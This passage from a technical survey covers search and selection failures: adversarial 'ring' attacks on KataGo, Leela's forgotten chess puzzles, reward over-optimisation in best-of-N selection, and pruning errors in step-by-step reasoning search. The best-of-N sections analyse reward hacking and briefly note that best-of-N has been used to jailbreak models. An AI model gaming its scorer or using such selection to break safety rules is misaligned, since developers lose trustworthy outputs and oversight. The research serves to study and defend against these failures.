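Most of the evidence suggests that KataGo misevaluates the position. The attack works even when KataGo doesn't search, so pruning isn't needed to explain it. When KataGo does search, each new search starts from the dangerous position, with the adversary's earlier moves already on the board. In a typical game, KataGo still estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

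Wu found that the error disappears if one edits a misjudged position so that the surrounding group no longer forms a closed ring, even if the stones inside remain enclosed. Wu suspects that the network has learned a faulty way to count liberties, the empty points next to a group. Each part of the network may add up the counts it receives from neighbouring points and pass on the total. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can go round and be added again, so the network overestimates the liberties of a group in danger. Wu gave this explanation a more than 70% chance of being broadly right.

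Wang and colleagues compared a ring of stones with a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. KataGo's network processed the two positions much alike until its 26th layer, where a few components responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those same components.

Low priors probably contribute too. The policy and value outputs share most of the network, so if the network treats the ring as safe, moves that attack the ring are likely to get low priors as well as poor values. Wu reported that both outputs changed dramatically in many ring positions once KataGo began training on them. Normally, visiting a move with a low prior can reveal that it is strong, but this correction fails when the value estimate contains the same mistake as the prior.

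With more search, undefended KataGo won more often, from about 3% of games at 4,096 visits to 28% at 10 million. A longer search can reach the capture, where the rules determine what happens to the stones, and can visit replies that a shorter search neglected. The win rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, again by capturing rings.

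*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. By then KataGo's developers had added many more positions, including some from newer attacks. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move.

Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a place where the rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but much less often when KataGo searched more. Extra search was a better defence here than it was against rings.

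For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary with a modest amount of search. But the last adversary, using about a quarter of the defence's computing, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks trained with little computing much less effective against longer searches.

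The third defence used a different kind of network. In KataGo's convolutional network, information spreads across the board from each point to its neighbours. If Wu's explanation depends on that design, another kind of network might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and estimated that it played at a top human level with 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

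That result rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, because a program that always plays a copy of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

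Developers can teach a Go program to beat a known attack with modest resources, but no published defence appears to withstand adversaries trained specifically against it. The latest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. It gained support for transformer networks in 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a new design alone to solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or replacing pure self-play with methods that maintain many different opponents.

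### Checkmates that Leela's network finds and then drops

KataGo's prior and value estimate seem to be wrong in the same cases. Sandmann and colleagues studied cases in Leela Chess Zero where usually only the prior was wrong, which makes it easier to see how a bad prior affects a search.

Leela's network processes a position in 15 layers. The researchers fed the result of each layer through the policy output to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many chess puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output ranked another move higher. The researchers collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. To make sure the network could follow the solution, they kept only puzzles in which it gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

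About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and nearly 46% ended in checkmate. In 68% of the puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy output preferred.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play. They used an old version of Stockfish to measure how much the moves preferred at each layer increased threats or protected the player's king, and found that later layers put more weight on safety. They then added a fixed adjustment to the network's internal activity just before its last layers, so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The adjustment, whose strength they chose on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

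On the 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed but failed 129 that the original had solved. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so the preference for safety may well be useful overall. The experiment shows that weakening this preference restores most of the lost solutions, but it doesn't fully explain how the last layers override them.

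### What the full search repairs

Leela normally searches before it moves, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles. They tested it with its usual prior and with one read from the second-to-last layer, leaving the value estimates unchanged. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move. One node means no search beyond the root.

| Nodes searched | Usual prior | Prior from the second-to-last layer |
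| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row is zero by definition because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy output gets wrong. The engine needed more search to find the same moves with the usual prior, but the difference had almost disappeared by 2,048 nodes. On 23,601 puzzles that the policy output already solved, the usual prior did better with very little search. The alternative scored 76.7% at one node, 98.6% at 8 and 99.6% at 32.

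These priors were wrong but not tiny. The usual prior for the correct move had a median of 15.9%, so under the PUCT rule the search would normally try the move almost at once. The results therefore provide little evidence about moves with priors near 0.01%.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that Leela uses in training, and its most-visited move was wrong in 49 puzzles, or 0.6%. Stockfish confirmed that the intended solutions were winning. In most of these cases, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits. A moderate mistake in the prior thus made Leela search longer, while a mistake in the value estimate could stop the search from choosing the winning move. The KataGo results fit this pattern, though the games and programs differ too much for a direct comparison.

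A poor prior seems to matter more in some other games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested AlphaZero-style programs on games that a solver can play perfectly. One was Chomp, in which players take turns removing part of a grid and whoever takes the last square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, the standard program matched the solver on 47.4% of moves and made at least one mistake in all 60 test games. The researchers then trained the policy output on the solver's answers and left the search method unchanged. The new program played all 60 games perfectly. The extra training may have improved the value estimates too, since both outputs come from one network.

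The same change was less effective in Connect Four. It raised agreement with the solver from 78.5% to 84.9%, but neither version played a game without a mistake. Some of those mistakes may have been harmless, because the solver gives faster wins higher scores, so a move that won more slowly could count as a mistake.

### From missed wins to missed dangers

The forgotten puzzles are all missed wins, because the move that Leela undervalues is its own.

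Extending the result to missed dangers is an inference. Leela uses the same network for the opponent's moves, so it may also give the opponent's winning sacrifices priors that are too low. That would make Leela's own position look safer than it is. Sandmann and colleagues' experiments start with the winning side to move, so they don't show how often this happens.

A direct test would start each puzzle one move earlier, with Leela playing the side that is about to allow the winning move. Leela would divide its visits among several moves of its own, so only part of its search would examine the dangerous one. Suppose a search of 2,048 nodes gives 128 of them to the move that allows the sacrifice. If the figures in the table carried over, Leela would fail to identify the sacrifice as the opponent's best reply in about 8% of these positions, compared with about 1% when all 2,048 nodes start from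 the puzzle position.

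## Do beam search and best-of-N remove rare bad outputs or select them?

A chess or Go program can miss a losing reply because it never examines it. Best-of-N scores every output it draws, so the fate of a rare bad output depends on how the scorer ranks it. Suppose the model produces a bad output with probability *p* on each draw:

- If the scorer always ranks it last, best-of-N returns it only when all N draws are bad, which has probability *p*^*N*.
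- If its rank has nothing to do with its badness, best-of-N returns it with probability *p*, the same as a single draw.
- If the scorer always ranks it first, one bad draw is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose each output has a 0.1% chance of being bad and best-of-N draws 64 independent samples. The chance of selecting a bad output is 1 in 10^192 if the scorer ranks bad outputs below all others, 0.1% if its scores are unrelated to whether an output is bad, and 6.2% if it ranks bad outputs above all others. Depending on the scorer, best-of-N can practically eliminate bad outputs or make them 62 times as common.

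Most bad outputs will rank somewhere in between. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact formula for any output, assuming that no two outputs tie. If a single draw scores lower than the bad output with probability *f*, best-of-N returns the bad output with probability

(*f* + *p*)^*N* − *f*^*N*

The table applies this formula to a bad output with a probability of 0.1% per draw.

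| Share of outputs that score lower | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.00005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.009% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 0.39% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0.008% |
| All the others | 0.40% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% |

With N = 64, best-of-N makes a bad output more common only if that output outscores about 94% of what the model writes. An average score is enough to remove it, so the scorer doesn't have to detect that it is disastrous.

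The danger comes from bad outputs that get high scores. If a scorer rates medical answers higher for being detailed and confident, the top-rated answer might be one with the wrong dose. Some people also select harmful outputs on purpose. Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-N to jailbreak models, which means getting them to break their safety rules.

### When more candidates make the result worse

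Drawing more candidates raises the winner's score, but past some point it can lower the winner's true quality. This is over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking.

For example, suppose that the true quality of ordinary outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scorer rates them correctly. One output in 1,000 is a disaster with a quality of −100, but the scorer ranks it above everything else. The average quality of a single draw is −0.1. Best-of-N at first raises the average, to 0.66 at N = 6, because it picks better ordinary outputs. The average then falls to 0.15 at N = 16 and about −4.0 at N = 64. The average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the scores would miss the decline.

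Smaller errors have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring output is often one the scorer has overrated.

In the classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then used the smaller models to select outputs. As selection became stronger, the gold score of the selected outputs rose and then fell.

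For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence from the base model, described below, and *α* and *β* depend on the scorer. According to this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence where it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data gave better results.

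*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. To use twice as much divergence, a developer would therefore have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

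### What divergence says about safety

The divergence in these studies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far selection has shifted the probabilities of the model's outputs. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and average over the outputs that selection returns. The usual formula for best-of-N is

log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

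With natural logarithms, this gives 3.17 nats (the unit of divergence) for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to repeat an output, which is typical of long texts.

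A small divergence is a poor guide to rare disasters, though it is often taken as a sign that the model's behaviour has not changed much. The formula depends only on N, so it gives the same value whether the scorer ranks the disaster first or last. Even a large proportional change in a rare event's probability adds little to the total. Raising one output from 0.1% to 6.2%, while keeping the relative frequencies of the others the same, produces a divergence of only 0.2 nats.

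Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as common, so with N = 64, a disaster that originally had a 0.1% chance stays below 6.4%. Knowing only that the KL divergence from the original model is 3.17 nats gives a much looser limit, since the disaster's probability could then be as high as 56%. Another method, such as training the model on the scores, could raise it that far with the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also warn against using divergence to compare different methods, and note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

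### Scoring errors with heavy tails

Developers often limit the divergence during training, hoping this will also limit the effect of the scorer's mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely.

One analysis models the score as true quality plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If the scores of the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, some modified version of the model can reach any given average score while diverging from the base model by an arbitrarily small amount.

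The modified model raises its average score, with little divergence from the base model, by producing rare, extreme outputs. Suppose the base model's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A modified model could exceed 1,000 in one output out of 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. That would add at least about 1 point to the average score, with a divergence of 0.013 nats. Exceeding 1,000,000 in one output out of a million would add about as much, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats.

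If true quality is not heavy-tailed, these modified models end up no better than the base model on average. The paper uses "catastrophic" only in this sense. The theorem does not show that the extreme outputs are harmful, although their rarity would make any harm hard to notice.

A second theorem covers choosing only outputs that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. It requires that:

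- the error is independent of true quality
- true quality has a finite average
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed
- extreme values of true quality are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

Under these conditions, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality down to the base model's level, because the highest scores come from enormous scoring errors that can occur on outputs of any quality. If extreme scoring errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead improves average quality without limit.

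Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually high. The best ones scored only about 2 points above normal and were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would mean a divergence of 13 nats.

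So there is little sign of heavy tails in these two models, although Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out extreme scores that their search didn't find. Light tails aren't enough for safety, because the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this condition fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation.

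In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact except on outputs within 1 point of average, where its errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed, but nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre outputs, so strict selection does not improve quality.

Capping the scores prevents the heavy-tailed problem. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested this on a method that adds a reward to each possible next token while the model writes. With a strong reward and no cap, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the outputs as good as or better than the alternative less than 40% of the time. Tightly capping the reward per token prevented this.

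Best-of-N would benefit less, because it uses only the order of the scores. Compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't change which output wins, and a hard cap matters only if several candidates reach it and tie. Capping losses as well as gains could hide a disaster. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

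### Limiting how far a high score can promote an output

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-N without assuming anything about tails. They measure the scorer's quality by *ε*², its average squared error on the base model's outputs. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of a good alternative way of answering by at most

*R* × *C* × log(*R*/*ε*) / *N* + √(*N* × *ε*²)

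*R* is the largest possible reward, and *C* is larger when the base model rarely writes the answers that the alternative would give. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

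Best-of-N can therefore often return a bad output when N is large, even if the scorer's average error is small. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and a scorer is exact on 999 outputs in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by a full point. Its average squared error is only 0.001. If the overrated output also scores higher than all the others, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an output's probability. It multiplies each output's original probability by

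max(0, (score − *λ*) / *β*)

where *β* sets the degree of caution and *λ* is chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1. In practice, the program estimates *λ* from N draws. It then goes through N candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

If scores run from 0 to 1 and *β* is 0.1, this makes an output at most about 10 times as common. A top-scoring disaster with a base probability of 0.1% would stay at or below about 1%, even with a huge N. The method removes outputs that score below *λ*, so it protects against low-scoring disasters, but it can still make high-scoring ones more common than they would be in a single draw.

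Best-of-10 has roughly the same limit of 10. But the pessimistic method achieves the best guarantee possible in Huang and colleagues' framework, which best-of-N generally can't do, even with an ideal N.

They tested both methods on questions with right and wrong answers, using up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single draw for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The pessimistic method used the best value of *β*.

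| Scorer | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 ± 1.13 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 4.10 ± 1.08 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.12 ± 0.95 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.44 ± 0.88 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-N did worse than a single draw, and pessimism prevented that drop. With the two strongest scorers, pessimism gave no benefit. Many of the differences on the other tests were not statistically significant.

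Poor scorers also discard good answers. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that, across 23 maths benchmarks, at least one of 8 draws was correct 79.8% of the time, but best-of-8 returned a correct answer only 72.7% of the time.

Several papers propose other safeguards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar, on the theory that the scorer is least reliable on them. The paper reports tests on reasoning tasks and presents the extension to safety only as an expectation. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several reward models and adjust the weight of each, which made selection more robust in their experiments. This should help most when the models make different mistakes, since combining them won't remove a disastrous output that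 they all overrate.

### Choosing N with the help of true scores

Khalaf and colleagues try to stop before over-optimisation begins. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs that have both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, which might come from a better model that takes more compute to run. It searches for the N at which the average true rating stops improving. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N that usually picks a high-scoring candidate but sometimes a lower one.

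One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a scorer that was wrong only for its top-rated responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When the top 5% were wrong, tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N by 10% once N reached about 50. Another experiment used small scorers trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Over-optimisation appeared in some of these runs, and tuning found the point where the true score peaked.

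HedgeTune relies on a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, which states that for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. This can't hold in general. If the disaster worth −100 in the earlier example outscores 99% of outputs instead of all of them, the average rises to about 0.7 at N = 6, falls to about −1.5 near N = 100, then climbs above 3 by N = 1,000. (Capping the quality of ordinary outputs at some distant value, so that the reward is bounded as the theorem requires, makes almost no difference.) A program that searches for a point where the average is flat could settle at the bottom of the dip.

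The sample of true ratings must also include a rating of the catastrophic response. In the experiment with trained scorers, Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 responses to each prompt. A response with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be missing from a sample of that size 88% of the time.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Some systems sample outputs until a verifier accepts one, for example until a piece of code passes its tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts can't fix that.

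Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 75% fail. A program that passes then has a 20/25, or 80%, chance of being correct, no matter how many attempts it took to find. Discarding the programs that fail reduces the share of wrong programs from 80% to 20%, but it raises the share with bugs that the tests miss from 5% to 20%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this on two sets of simple programming tasks that come with both a basic set of tests and a much larger one. They used the basic tests as the verifier and the larger set to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these wrong programs, and some of those models would not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

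They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that was accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free. Easy tasks are usually solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. At a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

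Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring harm, because it lets one bad output outweigh several good ones. But it assumes how harmful a bug is, and the bugs were ordinary ones, such as mishandling an empty list. If a hidden bug did 1,000 times as much harm as a correct program did good, resampling would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 accepted programs were wrong.

### The translation that beam search hid

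Best-of-N over-optimises when it searches too hard for a high score. Beam search can prevent this problem by failing to find the highest-scoring output. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) showed this for neural machine translation. Translation systems used beam search to look for the translation with the highest probability under the model, but before this paper nobody had been able to measure how often the search failed.

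Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search and used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. Adding a word to a partial translation always lowers its probability, so the program can safely drop any partial translation that is already less probable than some complete one. This is sound pruning, like alpha-beta. BLEU is a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher scores are better.

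| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word at a time, no alternatives | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

Exact search can return an empty output even when the model assigns it a very low probability. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending the translation before the first word. If it assigns each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 60%, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Random sampling would return the empty output about once in 10,000 attempts, while exact search would return it every time. Beam search with a width of ten would drop it at the first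 step if at least ten opening words were more probable.

Pruning therefore protected users from a serious defect and hid it from developers, who saw reasonable translations. Three other systems, including a highly tuned one, had the same defect and scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

An earlier warning sign was that larger beams found more probable translations but produced worse text. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, gives an example in which quality peaked at a beam of 10 and larger beams made the translations too short.

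Simple corrections did not fix the model. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the score by length produced translations of about the right length. But on the shorter sentences where they could run this test, exact search scored 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of 10. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) instead changed how the model was trained. With suitable settings, the most probable translation was more likely to be good, and beam search missed it less often.

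A fluent translation that reverses a safety warning would be harder to recognise than the empty translation, and beam search gives no general protection against it. Ordinary beam search always returns the same output for a given prompt, so if it ranks a translation with this error first, it returns the error every time, and otherwise it never does.

### Average quality and severe harm

None of these studies measures how often selection returns a severely harmful output. Gao et al. and Khalaf et al. report average reward, Huang et al. report accuracy on questions with known answers, and Stahlberg and Byrne report translation quality.

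Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead analyse the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one method's output beats another's. They argue that the win rate is closer to how developers train and test reward models, and they propose a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids reward hacking by this measure. But a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disaster as the same loss. In the example with a top-scoring disaster, best-of-64 would beat a single draw in about 92% of comparisons, even though its average value is −4.0 and the single draw's is −0.1.

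Researchers could test this more directly by scoring each known harmful output alongside a few thousand ordinary outputs for the same prompt and recording the share it outscores. They could then use Beirami and colleagues' formula to calculate whether selection would make that output rarer or more common at a given N, without waiting for the model to produce it. The sample must be much larger than N, because with N = 1,000 an output that beats 99% of the others becomes much rarer, while one that beats them all becomes hundreds of times as common.

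## What is discarded when reasoning models and agents search step by step?

In best-of-N, a scorer compares outputs only after all of them are complete. Many reasoning systems instead score solutions while the model is still writing them and drop the ones that look weak. This saves the computation needed to finish them, but the system must score each solution before its outcome is known.

### Searching over steps of reasoning

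A common method is beam search over whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. The language model generates several possible next steps for each partial solution. A process reward model (PRM), which rates each step in a chain of reasoning, scores the extended solutions, and the program keeps the few with the highest scores. With four partial solutions and six possible next steps for each, the program keeps four of the 24 extended solutions and discards 20. After ten rounds, it has discarded about 200.

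Some programs instead use an outcome value model. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) explain that a PRM predicts whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance that the partial solution will end in the right answer. These predictions can differ because a correct step can still lead to a dead end.

In a maths problem, the model chooses every step, so the search tree contains only decision nodes. Pruning a branch can discard the right answer, but it can't make the remaining branches look better than they are.

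When some of the reasoning is about what could go wrong, pruning can discard a warning. Suppose a model is planning a database upgrade. One partial solution describes the upgrade, and another includes a warning that it would erase last week's orders. If the scorer rates the first higher because it seems to make more progress, the program cuts the warning and the plan looks safer than it is. The experiments on step-by-step search mostly use problems with known answers, so they measure lost answers rather than lost warnings.

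### Why early scores are a poor guide

Cinquin and colleagues compared several searches on their 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and the PRM made for it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| At least one correct answer among 8 samples | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, best version | 71.9% |
| Keep one path, 6 proposals per step | 71.6% |
| Keep one path, 20 proposals per step | 71.2% |
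| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

The gap between best-of-8 and beam search was not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Choosing each step from 20 proposals instead of 6 didn't help either. Greedy best-first search extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree and stops at the first one it finishes, so it never compares finished solutions. The PRM's scores are most useful for that comparison.

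The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If half of all partial solutions would end correctly, and the scorer labeled half of all partial solutions "keep" and the other half "cut", it would cut 25% of the solutions that were going to be right at a correlation of 0.5, and about 32% at 0.37.

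Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect scorer. If the model would finish a partial solution correctly 70% of the time, no score can predict how a particular attempt will end. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to the PRM's training, which does not reliably identify which steps deserve credit for a correct answer. Early pruning is risky under either explanation.

The risk of losing every good path also grows with each cut. If each cut has a 97% chance of leaving at least one good path, the chance that one remains is 74% after ten cuts and 54% after twenty. Best-of-N avoids this buildup because it uses its scores to choose only once.

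Pruning early can still make sense, but only if the program can recognise a flawed start. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model seldom recovers from such a start, so finishing the solution mostly wastes computation. However, the PRM that Cinquin and colleagues tested was much worse at judging early steps than late ones.

### Good paths that the scorer cuts

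Yu and colleagues looked for the exact step at which searches went wrong. Using two 7-billion-parameter models, they compared how often beam search and repeated sampling produced at least one correct solution. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models on the MATH benchmark, where Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
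| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search helps when the program can finish only one solution, because the scorer helps it avoid many bad ones. With 32 solutions, repeated sampling tries many approaches, while beam search keeps only those the scorer rates highly. The losses are generally larger on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with.

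These figures apply only if someone can pick out the correct solution afterwards. A computer can do that for formal proofs, but a user who receives one answer would see a smaller difference.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidate partial solutions at each step. They had the language model finish each partial solution 4 or 16 times, depending on the benchmark, and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the language model had proposed at least one valid partial solution at some step, but the search had kept none of the valid ones. In the rest, the language model had failed to propose one.

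The searches failed most often where valid partial solutions were rarest. Random selection would show the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the scorer is biased against rare solutions. If 8 of 64 candidates are kept at random, a single valid candidate survives 12.5% of the time, while at least one of 8 valid candidates survives 68% of the time.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence of misranking. Instead of always keeping the top scorers, the program drew candidates at random, with higher scorers more likely to be drawn. This raised the rate at which a valid path survived by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gains on problems unlike those in training.

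A scorer can also give very different scores to equally good solutions. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) scored ten correct solutions to each of many school maths problems and found that the scores varied widely, especially on hard problems. They suspect that the scorer reacts to phrasing and style. It had also learned from small samples of completed solutions, which give noisy estimates of how promising a step is. Retraining it to reduce this noise and averaging several scorers raised the accuracy of best-first search from 82.4% to 84.7%.

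### Searches that come out ahead

Even before that improvement, best-first search slightly beat best-of-N in the same study, 82.4% to 81.9%, but generated about three times as much text. Cinquin and colleagues found the reverse, using different models and scorers.

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for search. With three language models on maths, coding and logic problems, beam search beat best-of-N by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The paper's own method did better still, by 6.9 to 8.2 points. It limits the number of partial solutions kept at each depth, but lets the program return to an earlier one if its current path starts to look bad.

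Once the program has filled its quota at some depth, it can no longer go back and extend shallower partial solutions. An optional rule can free space again by deleting partial solutions that begin the same way as one the program has just finished.

Another approach is to search over complete answers. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) combines generating new answers with refining existing ones, and reports better results than repeated sampling or standard MCTS on coding and engineering tasks with the leading models of the time. Xu and colleagues tested a version of that method with smaller models and found gains of only 0.8 to 2.4 points over best-of-N. Wei and colleagues say tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as it often can in maths and coding.

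Searching over steps therefore doesn't always do worse than best-of-N. A search can cut many good paths and still do better if it uses the saved computation well. That trade is sensible when losing a path means losing only one answer.

### Long reasoning without a tree

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are trained to write one long chain of thought, in which they can try an idea, notice a mistake and go back. Normally, no separate program keeps a list of branches or cuts the ones with low scores. An abandoned idea stays in the text, so the model can return to it.

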